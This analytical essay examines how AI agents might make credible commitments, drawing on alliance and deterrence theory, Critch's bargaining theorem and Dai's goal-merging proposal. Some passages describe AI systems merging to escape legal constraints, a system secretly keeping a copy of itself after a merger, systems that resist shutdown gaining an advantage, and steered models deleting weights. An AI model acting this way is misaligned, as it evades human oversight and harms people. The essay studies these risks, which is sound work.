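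Equal shares in a merged goal don't guarantee equal results either. If paperclips and thumbtacks need the same amount of steel, agents whose merged goal gives paperclips a 51% share would turn all the steel into paperclips. If thumbtacks need half as much steel, agents with equal shares would make only thumbtacks. To get some of each, the agents need a goal in which each extra unit counts for less as the number grows, or a separate agreement about quantities.

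Differences in belief make the bargain more complicated. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, studied two parties who build a machine to act for both of them but disagree about how the world works. The parties want a *Pareto optimal* policy, which means that no other policy would be better for one of them without being worse for the other. It seems natural to give the machine a fixed weight for each party's utility. Critch proved that this is not generally enough. At each step, a Pareto optimal machine must choose the action that maximises

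*w*₁ × P₁ × E₁ + *w*₂ × P₂ × E₂.

Here *w*₁ is the first party's starting weight, P₁ is the probability that this party's beliefs assigned to what the machine has observed, and E₁ is the utility this party would expect from the action. The other three terms are the same quantities for the second party. The machine therefore judges each party's interests by that party's own beliefs, and it shifts priority towards whichever party better predicted its observations. If the parties share beliefs, the weights stay fixed, as in an older theorem by the economist John Harsanyi.

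Critch's example is a robot that divides a cake between two owners. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. The first owner is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and the second is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to the first owner when it sees red and to the second when it sees green, each owner expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this to a guaranteed half, worth 20. In effect they have made a bet, and no fixed pair of weights can produce a policy that gives both an expected 27.

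But only one of them can win the bet. If the weights start equal, a red cake shifts them to 9 to 1, and the second owner gets nothing. If the owners disagreed in the same way about three independent observations and the first was right each time, the ratio would reach 729 to 1. So an agent that inspects a partner's merged goal and finds equal weights also needs to know the beliefs attached to each weight and how the weights will change.

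The theorem applies to agents that merge their goals as well as to people who build a machine, provided that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree, and know the policy the machine will follow. It does not determine the starting weights, since a machine that serves only one party is also Pareto optimal. Critch adds that, for a negotiation to work, each party must do at least as well as it would without a deal, and that each may exaggerate how well it would do without one to win a larger share. So the parties may need credible signals to agree on the merged goal.

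### Dai's proposal to merge

Nine years earlier, Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, had suggested that AI systems might merge completely. Dai compares this with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss opportunities when one knows something the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but find it harder to get managers and employees to serve the whole company. Two AI systems could avoid this difficulty by building a third system that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, then giving it all their information and physical assets. They would need to check the new system only while building it, which Dai thinks is much easier than checking the code an existing system is running.

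Dai proposes that minds that can't merge but can modify themselves each adopt the common goal, with a trusted third party to verify the change. Dai infers that a society of AI systems might combine voluntarily until only one remains. Groups that rely on a third party might stop at two, because no third party would be left to verify the last merger.

Critch's theorem corrects one detail of this proposal, Dai's definition of the merged goal as a weighted average of the utility functions combined with a weighted average of the beliefs. With equal weights, a robot built that way would always split the cake, so each owner would have an expected utility of 20 instead of 27.

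A later forum post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, argues that AI systems may not need laws if they can settle their conflicts by merging, so people can't count on being protected by laws the systems keep for their own sake. It also argues that a system that lets people shut it down or change it may be unable to merge with one that doesn't, which would put the safer system at a disadvantage.

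Among other objections, commenters argued that people often fail to cooperate because they can't agree how to divide the gains, and merging doesn't remove that problem. The reply was that enforcement is usually the bigger obstacle. Suppose everyone knows that country A would win a war against country B with probability 0.9, and that the war would cost each side $1 trillion. They could settle the outcome by rolling a ten-sided die and save the money. But if A lost the roll, it could still go to war, so agreeing to the roll would raise B's chance of being conquered from 0.9 to 0.99. If both countries had the same goal, A would have no reason to fight after losing the roll.

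Another objection was that advanced AI systems may have no explicit utility function to average. The proposed answer was to find the parts of each neural network that encode its goals and optimise for a weighted average of their outputs, but nobody has shown that a capable system's goals can be separated in this way. A commenter pointed out that software can copy itself anywhere, which makes it easier to break an agreement and escape punishment. This seems a particular problem for Dai's proposal, because a system that claims to have handed over everything could have kept a copy of itself and some of its assets. The proposal concerns hypothetical systems, and current ones can't merge in this way.

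### Abandonment and entrapment

Political scientists have studied alliances between states for much longer, usually assuming that a government can't choose what it wants. Glenn Snyder described two fears that every ally has to balance. *Abandonment* means that a partner fails to help when needed, and *entrapment* means that a partner drags its ally into a conflict over interests the ally doesn't share. A firmer commitment makes abandonment less likely but entrapment more likely. It also weakens the committed ally's bargaining position, because the partner can take its help for granted.

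A weight on a partner's welfare creates the same dilemma. Suppose an agent's partner is thinking of picking a fight with a rival. If the agent joins in, the partner gains 3 and the agent loses 4. If the agent stays out, the partner loses 7 and the agent loses nothing. Once the fight has started, joining leaves the agent 4 worse off and the partner 10 better off, so the agent joins if its weight is at least 0.4. But it would rather there were no fight unless its weight is above 4/3. A partner that sees a weight of 0.8 knows that the agent will join, so it picks the fight.

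Suppose instead that the rival attacks without provocation, and that the agent again loses 4 by helping and the partner gains 10. The threshold is still 0.4, so in this example every weight high enough to prevent abandonment also allows entrapment.

Treaties deal with this by specifying when an ally has to help. The United States limited its obligations under the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization to communist aggression. Storm (2023), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, notes that the treaty therefore didn't oblige the United States to defend Pakistan, a fellow member, when India attacked it in 1971, although a separate agreement with Pakistan did. *Crafting Commitment*, Leppo's dissertation on alliance negotiations, treats precise wording and joint institutions as two ways for states to manage abandonment and entrapment.

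An agent could write a condition of this kind into its goal. Suppose it is selfish, except that it loses 5 points if it fails to defend a partner against an unprovoked attack. It would then help in the second case, where it loses only 4 points by helping, and stay out in the first. Snyder's dilemma therefore applies to agents that value a partner's welfare, but agents that value a narrow kind of loyalty can partly escape it. These loyal agents still have to work out who started the fight, and a partner could provoke a rival in ways that are hard to see.

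Scholars disagree about how often alliances draw states into their allies' wars. Peh, Park and Paik (2026) note that alliances can also reduce conflict by enabling states to restrain their allies. A state can do this by warning its ally that it will stay out of a reckless war. An agent that visibly puts a large, unconditional weight on its partner's welfare can't make that warning credible.

### Peacetime costs and reassurance

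James Morrow's *Alliances, Credibility, and Peacetime Costs* (1994) explains how an alliance can be informative even though no court can enforce it. Allies often coordinate their forces and foreign policies in peacetime, and a state with little interest in its partner's survival would not think the expense worthwhile. This is a form of sinking costs. Suppose one state would lose 10 if its partner fell, another would lose only 4, and a close alliance reduces the chance of the partner falling by 0.3. The alliance is worth 3 to the first state and 1.2 to the second. If it costs 2 to maintain, only the first state will maintain it, so a rival can infer that a state in such an alliance has a strong interest in its partner.

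Some statistical evidence supports this. A press release from Rice University, *Allies' military strength, foreign-policy positions important for deterring potential challengers* (2015), reports a study of alliances and disputes from 1816 to 2000. States whose alliances required a high level of peacetime military coordination were 23% less likely to be the target of a militarised dispute than those whose alliances required a low level. But coordination also makes allies better at fighting together, so the difference may reflect strength as well as credibility. Research by DiGiuseppe on American alliances provides similar support. An alliance with the United States had a negligible effect on military spending unless the United States added other signals of support. With those signals, both its allies and their rivals spent less.

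Morrow's argument only partly carries over to agents that can change their goals. An agent that would originally have lost only 4 could change its goal so that it would lose 10, and would then willingly pay the 2. But by its original goal, it would be paying 2 for something worth 1.2, so it wouldn't make the change unless it expected to gain in some other way. The larger difference is that peacetime spending shows what an agent valued when it spent the money, which is usually a fair guide to what a state will value next year but a weaker one for an agent that can change its goals. Joint systems that the partners would lose by separating still give such an agent a reason to stay in the alliance.

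Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) deals with two sides that might both prefer to cooperate but can't be sure of each other. Kydd defines trust as the belief that the other side would rather return your cooperation than exploit it. A state can earn this trust by taking a risk that an aggressive state wouldn't take. Kydd applies the theory to the end of the Cold War, when Soviet concessions, including large cuts in troops, persuaded Western governments that Soviet aims had changed.

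The loyal agent in the prisoner's dilemma shows why reassurance matters. It loses 3 points by defecting on a cooperator, so it wants to cooperate with anyone who will do the same. If both sides move at once and it thinks the partner will cooperate with probability *q*, it expects 3*q* from cooperating and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) from defecting. It therefore cooperates only if *q* is at least 1/2. Two loyal agents that each put *q* at 0.4 will both defect and earn 1 point each, instead of the 3 each would have earned if both had cooperated.

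Kydd's theory of reassurance also applies to agents that can change their goals, but these agents have an option that his states lack. A state that wants to exploit its rival can only pretend that it doesn't, while an agent with the same aim could give it up and show the change. However, a risky concession is weaker evidence from such an agent than from a state, because the agent might accept the risk and then change its goal again.

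### How often allies keep their promises

Early statistical studies found that states joined their allies in war only about a quarter of the time. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, pointed out that many treaties apply only to particular enemies or regions, and many don't require allies to fight. They checked what each treaty promised and whether the war met its conditions, and found that states had honoured their commitments 74.5% of the time. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (2018) extended the data to 2003 and found a lower rate.

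| Study | Wars covered | What it counted | Share honoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabrosky; Siverson and King | Up to 1965 | Whether allies joined the war | 27%; 23% |
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816 to the Second World War | Whether states did what the treaty required | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, all treaties | 1816–2003 | The same | 50% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, defence pacts | 1816–2003 | The same | 41.18% |

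The rate at which states honoured their alliance commitments fell steeply after 1945. In Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data, Storm counts 59 occasions before 1945 on which war tested an alliance, and 43 from 1945 onwards. The overall rate of 41.18% means that states honoured 42 of these 102 commitments. Storm also gives a rate of 13.95% for defence pacts without stating the period. This matches 6 out of 43, so it is probably the rate from 1945 onwards. If so, states honoured 36 of the 59 earlier commitments, or about 61%.

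Storm argues that these figures make alliances look less reliable than they are. The data include only wars between states, so they omit the attacks of 11 September 2001, the only time NATO has invoked its promise of collective defence. A state was counted as honouring a defence pact only if it sent at least 1,000 troops to the war or suffered at least 100 battle deaths. Providing weapons or bases, or using force on a smaller scale, did not count. Many treaties are also vague. Most of the United States' bilateral defence treaties only require each side to "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes".

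The most serious problem is selection, because an alliance that deters every attack never enters the data. Suppose 80 of 100 alliances are reliable, and rivals, who can roughly tell which, attack 4 of the 80 reliable alliances and 12 of the 20 unreliable ones. Researchers would find that allies kept their promises in 4 of 16 wars, or 25%, although 80% of the alliances were reliable. In the real data, war tested 53% of the defence alliances active before 1945 but only 19% of those active from 1945 to 2003.

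The percentages describe governments, whose leaders and interests change and whose aims outsiders can't inspect, so they don't carry over to AI agents. The problem of selection still applies, because if agents can partly read one another's goals, they will mostly test the partnerships that look weak. The record of broken promises will then make partnerships in general look worse than they are. The problem of wording also applies. If an agent values "honouring its obligations", its usefulness as an ally depends on how it defines an obligation.

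IGCC's *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners* reports that states' reliability as allies depends on the strategic situation and on opportunities to back out, and that democracy and shared values don't explain it. Two governments can share values without either caring much about the other's welfare, so this finding doesn't necessarily count against cooperative weights. In the prisoner's dilemma, a weight above 2/3 directly changes the agent's choice. But opportunities to back out would matter at least as much for an agent as for a state if the agent can remove the weight when a war begins.

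A broken promise may not damage an ally's other partnerships either. Henry, in *Reliability and Alliance Interdependence*, argues that if the United States abandoned one ally, other allies might welcome it if they feared a wider war more than disloyalty. This probably applies to AI agents too, because an agent's partners will care more about the weight it puts on their welfare than the weight it puts on everyone else's. If they can read its goal, they can check that weight directly instead of inferring it from how the agent treated someone else.

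### Whether alliances deter war

An alliance can succeed without any member having to keep its promise, if it deters rivals from attacking. Seung-Whan Choi's *Do Alliances Deter War?* (2025) found that alliances in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries tended, overall, to deter war. But Williams's textbook chapter *Alliances and War*, which examined pairs of states from 1816 to 2014 and treated each state in turn as the possible attacker, found that states with defensive allies were neither significantly less likely to be attacked nor significantly more likely to attack. Williams suspects that the measure was too crude, because it included alliances that couldn't have applied to the attacker in question. A 2011 study by Johnson and Leeds, which excluded secret and irrelevant treaties, found strong evidence of deterrence.

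Cause and effect are also hard to separate. States that expect an attack have the most reason to look for allies, so alliances could reduce the risk of war and still be common where wars break out.

Some alliances may also provoke war. Williams describes how a rival that expects an alliance to weaken its position may attack before that happens, and how a state with allies may take more risks because others will bear part of the harm. A weight of 0.8 created the second problem in the example of the partner that picked a fight. The first problem depends on timing, because states negotiate over months or years and their rivals can see an alliance coming. Two agents that could merge their goals in minutes would leave rivals little time to attack first, but rivals that knew this might attack before any merger was in sight.

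For Choi's finding to apply to AI agents, rivals would have to see how much weight the agents put on each other's welfare and believe it was enough to make the agents fight for each other. An alliance that only its members can verify may hold together well in a war, but it does not deter rivals from starting one.

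## Weight on punishment, compared with deterrence theory

An agent without allies can still try to deter rivals by putting weight on punishment in its goal, so that it wants to retaliate. Suppose a rival chooses whether to attack, and the agent then chooses whether to retaliate.

| What happens | Agent's payoff | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 |
| Rival attacks, agent does nothing | −6 | 5 |
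| Rival attacks, agent retaliates | −9 | −7 |

If the agent retaliates, it loses 3 more and the rival loses 12. A selfish agent would accept the loss of 6 rather than retaliate, so a rival that knows the agent is selfish will attack, whatever the agent has threatened.

Now suppose the agent's goal adds *v* for each unit of harm that its retaliation does. Retaliating scores −9 + 12*v* and doing nothing scores −6, so the agent retaliates when

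−9 + 12*v* ≥ −6, which means *v* ≥ 1/4.

The threshold is what the agent loses by retaliating, 3, divided by what the rival loses, 12, which is 0.25. The rival can be deterred without being certain that the agent will retaliate. If it gives retaliation a probability of *r*, its expected payoff from attacking is 5 − 12*r*, which is worse than peace when *r* is above 5/12, or about 0.42.

If the rival attacks anyway, the agent loses 9 by its original goal, instead of the 6 it would have lost without the change. An attack was certain before the change. If the chance of attack is *a* afterward, the agent expects to lose 9*a*, so the change helps only if *a* is below 2/3. If the chance of attack had been 1/2 before the change, the agent would have expected to lose only 3, and the change would have to bring the chance below 1/3.

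*Credible Commitments* points out that an agent bears the loss from a threat when the threat fails, but from a promise when the promise succeeds. In the promise game the agent gave up 4 each time Alice trusted it. With a punitive weight that deters every attack, the agent loses nothing by its original goal, which makes it tempting to threaten too much. If the agent doubled its retaliation, giving up 6 to inflict a harm of 24, it would deter even a rival that gave retaliation only a 5/24 chance. But it would then lose 12 each time deterrence failed, and the change would be worthwhile only if the chance of attack fell below 1/2.

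### Why the weight should apply only to attackers

A punitive weight can also be too high. At 0.5, the agent scores −3 when a rival attacks and it retaliates, so it still prefers peace. At 0.8, it scores 0.6, which is more than the 0 it gets from peace, so it has a reason to provoke an attack. In this game the useful range runs from 1/4 to 3/4. The agent can avoid the upper limit if it instead loses at least 3 points for leaving an attack unanswered and gains nothing from harming the rival. It will then retaliate but will never want anyone to attack it.

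The worst case is a weight that applies to everyone. An agent that values each unit of harm to anyone else at 0.5 would give up 3 to inflict 12 on a neighbour that had done nothing. This gives the neighbour a reason to attack, which the weight was supposed to prevent. The neighbour is punished either way, but attacking gains it 5, so it can expect −7 if it attacks and −12 if it doesn't.

More generally, suppose the agent punishes a rival with probability *r* if the rival attacks and with probability *f* if it doesn't. The rival expects 5 − 12*r* from attacking and −12*f* from peace, so it prefers peace only when *r* − *f* is above 5/12. Deterrence therefore depends on how much more likely the agent is to punish a rival that attacks than one that doesn't.

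In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton define an agent as spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences. They count vengefulness towards wrongdoers as one kind of spite, alongside a general wish to harm others and hostility to particular groups. By their definition, even a carefully limited weight on punishment is spite. They want developers to keep such preferences out of AI systems, because a spiteful agent minds destructive conflict less than a selfish agent does and values winning more.

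Macé and colleagues describe four ways that training could produce spite without anyone intending it:

- Training could favour spite because it makes others more compliant, which is the mechanism in the threat game.
- Harming others could itself raise an agent's reward. If a contest between two agents rewards only the winning margin, an agent that spends 3 to take 12 from its opponent gains 9.
- An agent that learns from people could copy their habit of retaliating when it doesn't benefit them.
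- An agent could learn a reasonable rule about punishment and then apply it too widely.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* warns tournament organisers about the second route, because ranking entrants gives each one a reason to make the others fail.

Training may also fail to correct harsh punishments. Suppose agents learn to cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever. Nobody betrays anyone, so no agent carries out the punishment during training or learns that it is excessive. People may have a similar problem. Macé and colleagues cite a review by Jackson and colleagues, which found evidence that people don't consciously consider deterrence when deciding how to take revenge, and that they sometimes take revenge in ways that wouldn't deter anyone.

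These are mostly arguments about how training could go, and there is little direct evidence about current systems. In tests reported in *The Pain Axis* (2026), language models never chose to delete another model's weights (the numbers that training produces) when they could do nothing instead. When the experimenters altered the models' internal activity along a direction associated with pain, the rate rose to 58%, compared with 21% for alterations in random directions. But the same alteration led the models to delete their own weights 75% of the time, so it seems to have made them generally destructive rather than spiteful.

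Removing spite could leave a well-intentioned AI system open to exploitation, because rivals would have less to fear from it. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, because other agents may know little about what shaped the system's preferences or may already have committed to a course of action. If that is right, punitive weights also deter less than they do in the threat game. An agent that adopted one could then take losses from retaliating and get few of the benefits.

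They also point out that developers will sometimes want a system to punish uncooperative behaviour, and nobody yet has a good test for telling justified punishment from spite. An observer can't tell them apart from one retaliation, because in the threat game an agent with a conditional weight and one with an unconditional weight do the same thing to an attacker. The observer would have to see how each treats a neighbour that has stayed peaceful.

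### Refusing blackmail

An agent can also change its goal to resist other agents' threats. Suppose a blackmailer demands 3 and threatens to do 10 worth of harm, though it would lose 1 by doing so. If the agent believes the threat, it will give in, to lose 3 rather than 10. Miller and colleagues suggest that the agent could publicly change its goal to include a large penalty for giving in. Any penalty above 7 would make it refuse. A blackmailer that knows this can expect no payment and would only lose by carrying out the threat, so it should look for another victim.

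Judged by its original goal, the agent has exchanged a certain loss of 3 for a possible loss of 10, so the change is worthwhile only if the chance that someone carries out the threat is below 0.3. This limit is the demand divided by the harm, so refusing is hardest to justify when the demand is small and the harm is enormous. The extreme case is *Pascal's mugging*, in which someone demands a little and threatens an astronomical harm that they almost certainly can't inflict. Miller and colleagues suggest that an agent might protect itself by coming to value revenge on anyone who tries this, or by ceasing to care about the kind of very improbable harm the mugger threatens. Ignoring such harms is risky if the agent can't tell the mugger's inventions from real dangers.

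Blackmailers can use the same method. To succeed, a blackmailer has to convince its victim that it will do harm if the victim refuses and hold back if the victim complies. Visibly changing its goal could make both the threat and the promise believable.

It is also hard to define what the agent should refuse. Suppose two agents must agree how to split $100 or get nothing, and one has adopted a goal that makes any share below $80 terrible for it. The other will probably accept $20. If both have this goal, they get nothing. Miller and colleagues think this is close to blackmail, but ask how it differs from a reasonable request for $50, or from a barista who won't sell a coffee for less than $3.95.

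One possible test is whether one party would have been better off if the two had never met. This is true of a kidnapper's victims but not of the barista's customers. The demand for $80 uses the same sort of commitment as a threat, but by this test it is ordinary bargaining, because the other agent still leaves with $20. The test is less clear when the parties already have a relationship. *Credible Commitments* gives cutting off economic aid to North Korea as an example of a punishment, but a country that had never given aid would be doing nothing wrong by withholding it.

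An agent that defines blackmail too broadly will refuse ordinary trades, or refuse to pay an enemy to become an ally when that would be worthwhile. If its definition is too narrow, a blackmailer can exploit this by presenting a demand as the condition for continuing some favour.

### Acquiring an intention

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling distinguishes threats that are credible by themselves from those that a government has to make credible. For example, nobody doubted that American troops would defend California, but some French people doubted that they would defend France. He argues that deterring attacks on distant allies requires having the intention to fight, "even deliberately acquiring" it, and communicating it persuasively.

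Schelling considered a change of character as one way to make threats convincing. He retells a story from a Joseph Conrad novel about a chemist who supplies explosives to anarchists and always carries some in his pocket. The police leave him alone because they believe that he would blow himself up. The chemist says that the explosives would not protect him without their belief in his will to use them. But Schelling thought that governments can't easily change their character, and that becoming fanatical would be a large sacrifice to make for convincing threats. He thought they have to change their situation instead, as an army does when it burns the bridge behind it. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a later reminiscence, Schelling quotes his early formulation of the idea, that power over an adversary may depend on "the power to bind oneself".

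A punitive weight is the change of character that Schelling set aside, and it deals with a problem he thought serious. If the United States announced that it would start a general war over some minor offence, he expected Soviet leaders to assume that it would reconsider and find a way to give them one more chance. An army that has burned its bridge can't retreat even if it reconsiders, whereas an agent with a punitive weight still can, but its changed goal leads it to the same decision each time. With a weight of 0.5, it scores −3 for retaliating and −6 for holding back. The disadvantage is that a goal is much harder for an enemy to see than a burned bridge, which is visible from a distance.

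The doubt about France also takes a different form for an agent that can change its goal. Suppose the rival attacks the agent's ally, and the ally loses 6 while the agent loses nothing. If retaliation can't undo the damage, a weight on the ally's welfare gives the agent no reason to retaliate, but a punitive weight of 1/4 that covers attacks on the ally does. President Kennedy made a similar commitment in October 1962, declaring that the United States would treat a nuclear missile launched from Cuba against any nation in the Western hemisphere as a Soviet attack on the United States. An agent could write such a commitment into its goal, which would make its threat to defend an ally as credible as its threat to defend itself. But it has less reason to make this change for an ally than for itself. If, by its original goal, it gains 1 from protecting the ally and loses 3 by retaliating, the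 change benefits it only when the remaining chance of attack is below 1/4, compared with 2/3 for its own defence.

### Leaving something to chance

Schelling also described threats that work by creating a risk. History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* retells his example of two climbers arguing while roped together at the edge of a crevasse. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, because both would die. But one of them can move closer to the edge, where either might slip, and the other may give in to end the danger.

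The threat game allows something similar. Since the rival stays away when retaliation is more likely than 5/12, the agent could commit to retaliating only half the time. The rival would then expect −1 from attacking. If the threat failed, the agent would lose 1.5 on average instead of 3, so it would benefit from the change as long as the chance of attack was below 0.8.

Schelling's climber can slip without choosing to, but an agent has to choose to act on its own coin toss. If its punitive weight is 0.5 and the coin comes up for holding back, it still prefers to retaliate. To hold back, it would also need to value following the coin, and the rival would need to see that value too. The agent could instead hand the coin toss to a device outside its control, which would be closer to Schelling's idea.

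States may use such tactics much less than his theory suggests. Reiter examines the main crises of the Cold War and argues that governments never deliberately created a risk of accidental war to win concessions. He finds that since 1945 crises have almost never escalated to war by accident, and that fear of this has almost never made a government back down. He argues the same about the other ways states are supposed to commit themselves. Since 1945 they have written alliance treaties that leave them room to stay out of a war, and they have sent small forces abroad for reasons other than creating a *tripwire*, a force whose deaths would oblige the country that sent it to fight.

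Reiter's explanation is that leaders want to be able to avoid "the wrong war". This fits the threat game when retaliating does the agent serious harm. If retaliating lowers the agent's payoff by *c*, the change benefits the agent when the remaining chance of attack is below 6/(6 + *c*). That limit is about 67% when *c* is 3 and about 2% when *c* is 300. An agent that risks destruction by retaliating would have the same reason as a nuclear state to keep the option of not retaliating, unlike an agent that retaliates by ending a contract or withholding data.

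Some governments have tried to look as if their character had changed. Reiter argues that Mao, Khrushchev and Nixon all feigned madness and gained nothing by it, because observers usually dismiss such performances. He adds, in *Leaders without Reason and Machines without Souls*, that the way countries select their leaders keeps the truly mad leaders that madman theory needs from coming to power. Developers and operators select AI agents too, and they might refuse to deploy a vengeful one. But an operator could also choose such an agent for its deterrent effect. Schelling mentions proposals to give German troops control of nuclear weapons on the grounds that Soviet leaders knew the Germans would be less reluctant than Americans to use them.

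Economists call this *strategic delegation*. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä gives the example of a company that makes its manager responsible for staying in a market rather than for profit, which changes how the manager will respond to a competitor that tries to enter. Leskelä notes that this moves the credibility problem without solving it. The competitor still has to believe that the manager has those incentives, and an AI delegate may be as hard to read as the agent that appointed it.

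### Audience costs

A leader who threatens force in public and then backs down may lose support at home. Political scientists call this loss an *audience cost*, a term Fearon introduced in 1994. He argued that leaders of democracies face higher audience costs, and that their threats are therefore more credible. In the threat game, an audience cost of at least 3 for failing to retaliate would have the same effect as a punitive weight of at least 1/4.

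Studies of real crises disagree about whether audience costs matter much. Two statistical studies from 2001 supported the claim that democracies make more effective threats. In 2012, Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser argued that the existing data couldn't settle the question. They assembled a new dataset of military threats and found no relationship between a threat's success and the type of government that made it. Marc Trachtenberg studied a dozen crises between great powers and found no sign that audience costs affected them. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard also found no sign of an effect in crises since 1945, and argued that leaders rarely make threats clear enough for anyone to hold them to.

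Survey experiments have been more favourable to the theory. In several, members of the public who read about a leader backing down from a threat judged that leader more harshly. But opinions about an invented leader don't show that real leaders fear the public's reaction, or that foreign governments notice it. Real crises are also a difficult test, because leaders who would be punished severely for backing down have the most reason to avoid empty threats, and so might never receive the punishment that makes their threats believable.

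An audience can forgive a leader who backs down. A 2019 experiment by Evers, Fisher and Schaaf found that American presidents could reduce the penalty by saying that backing down served the national interest. An agent that has made retaliation part of its goal has no audience to persuade, so it can't use this excuse, though it may still avoid retaliating if its goal defines "attack" loosely. On the other hand, a foreign government can follow a democracy's elections and newspapers, and doesn't need to look inside the leader's mind.

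### When deterrence frightens peaceful rivals

In a *security dilemma*, the steps one side takes to protect itself make others feel less safe, which gives them a reason to arm or to attack first. An agent's weight on punishment could create this dilemma, because a neighbour may not be able to tell whether the agent wants to punish attackers or to harm everyone.

Suppose a neighbour has nothing to gain from a war. It knows the agent would do 12 units of harm to an attacker, and it believes the agent would do the same to a peaceful neighbour with probability *s*. Striking first would halve the harm the agent can do. The neighbour expects a payoff of −6 from attacking and −12*s* from staying peaceful, so it attacks when *s* is above 1/2. If striking first removed three-quarters of the harm, it would attack when *s* was above 1/4.

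The fear can also reinforce itself. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) examines whether two rational players could each become more likely to attack because each fears what the other fears. In this example, an agent that thought its neighbour was close to 1/2 might strike first to protect itself. The neighbour could anticipate this and have more reason to attack, even if it correctly believed that the agent bore it no ill will.

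States face the security dilemma partly because the same tank can defend or invade. An agent's goal can separate defence from aggression precisely, by giving weight to punishing only those who attack. The agent could reassure its neighbours by showing them this full condition as well as the size of the weight. A neighbour that saw only a large weight on punishment couldn't rule out that it would be safer with an agent that had none.

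### Automatic retaliation

A machine that retaliates without human approval leaves no chance to reconsider. In 1960 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn imagined a computer, linked to nuclear bombs, that would destroy the Earth if anyone attacked the United States and that nobody could stop. *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (Air Force Magazine, 2014) explains that he meant the example to show the absurdity of the prevailing view of nuclear war.

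The Soviet Union later built something less extreme, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand. Blair (1993) described a secret system that could launch thousands of warheads automatically if an attack killed the top commanders, and wrote that the Soviet Union had exercised it in November 1984. In other accounts, people made the final decision. According to Engadget's *The Soviets once tasked an AI with our mutually assured destruction*, if the system detected signs of an attack, it tested its communications with the General Staff. It stayed dormant if the links were working and otherwise passed the decision to an officer in a bunker. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) mentions three officers. Reiter also concludes that Perimeter did not let computers start a nuclear war, so even this system doesn't seem to have fully committed its makers to retaliating.

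It was also flawed as a deterrent because the Soviet government kept it secret, and a rival can't take account of retaliation it doesn't know about. A punitive weight that nobody can see doesn't deter attacks either, and it leaves the agent worse off by its original goal whenever someone attacks.

Air University's *America Needs a Dead Hand* suggests that the United States may need an automated response based on AI, because leaders have less and less time to react to an attack. According to War on the Rocks, a computer would carry out a nuclear threat even if doing so were irrational, so delegating the decision to one ties a leader's hands more literally. The article adds that the computer could malfunction.

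Even a small risk of malfunction accumulates over time. If a system has a 1% chance each year of retaliating against an attack that never happened, it has about a 40% chance of doing so at least once in 50 years. Leskelä notes that unusual weather has led to mistaken near-launches, and RAND lists a false indication from Dead Hand as one way Russia might launch by accident. False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a rival gains less from staying peaceful if it expects punishment anyway.

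A punitive goal has an advantage over such a device, because an agent that wants to punish attackers has a reason to check who they are. But a higher weight on punishment makes the agent act on weaker evidence. Suppose the agent has been harmed and thinks a particular rival is responsible with probability *q*. If its weight on punishment is *v*, it values retaliating at 12*vq* and loses 3 by doing it, so it retaliates when *q* is at least 1/(4*v*). With a weight of 0.25, it has to be certain. With a weight of 0.5, it retaliates at a probability as low as 1/2, and with a weight of 1, as low as 1/4, when the rival is probably innocent. The agent can correct this by also giving weight to harm done to innocent parties.

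It isn't clear how much human decision-makers would respond to such details. In 2023, for CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security played out a crisis between two nuclear states. The researchers randomly split the players into two groups and told only one how far the rival had adopted AI. They found no significant difference in how the groups first responded. With so few players, the exercise could easily have missed a moderate effect, and it concerned the rival's capabilities rather than its goals. The researchers also warned that attacking a rival's information networks could blind it and set off a dead-hand system.

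### Whether threats are harder to make credible than promises

Leskelä argues that AI systems may find it much easier to make credible promises than credible threats. Others may have to do a lot of work to verify a complicated agent's intentions. A partner that hopes to benefit from a promise will do its share of that work, but the target of a threat can refuse to do any. Schelling made a similar point about people when he wrote that a threat can't work if the other side can't hear or understand it, and that "you very likely will not even make it".

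The promise game and the threat game show when this argument holds. Suppose the agent first learns whether the other player will inspect its goal, then decides whether to change that goal. The table shows what the other player gets.

| Other player's policy | Alice in the promise game | Rival in the threat game |
|---|---|---|
| Known to inspect | 4 | 0 |
| Known not to inspect | 0 | 5 |

If Alice is known to inspect, the agent takes on a cooperative weight and she gets her reward. If the rival is known to inspect, the agent takes on a punitive weight and the rival has to stay away. But if the rival is known never to inspect, the agent has no reason to change its goal, so the rival can attack safely. This supports Leskelä's argument.

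The result changes if the agent has already settled its goal. Suppose Alice and the rival each put a probability of 0.3 on the agent having the weight that matters to them. If Alice doesn't inspect, she plays Mean and gets 0. If she does, she can play Nice with only the trustworthy 30% of agents and expects 1.2. The rival expects 1.4 if it attacks without inspecting, and 3.5 if it inspects and attacks only the 70% that won't retaliate. The rival therefore has more reason to inspect, since it gains 2.1 from doing so and Alice gains 1.2.

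A target therefore benefits from refusing to inspect only if the agent learns of the refusal before it fixes its goal, and believes it. Once the goal is fixed, the target would like to look, so its announcement that it won't look isn't credible unless it can commit to not looking. Leskelä accepts that an agent could commit to a threat whether or not the target listens, but considers this unwise. In the threat game, that is right if the target never looks, because the agent would lose 9 instead of 6.

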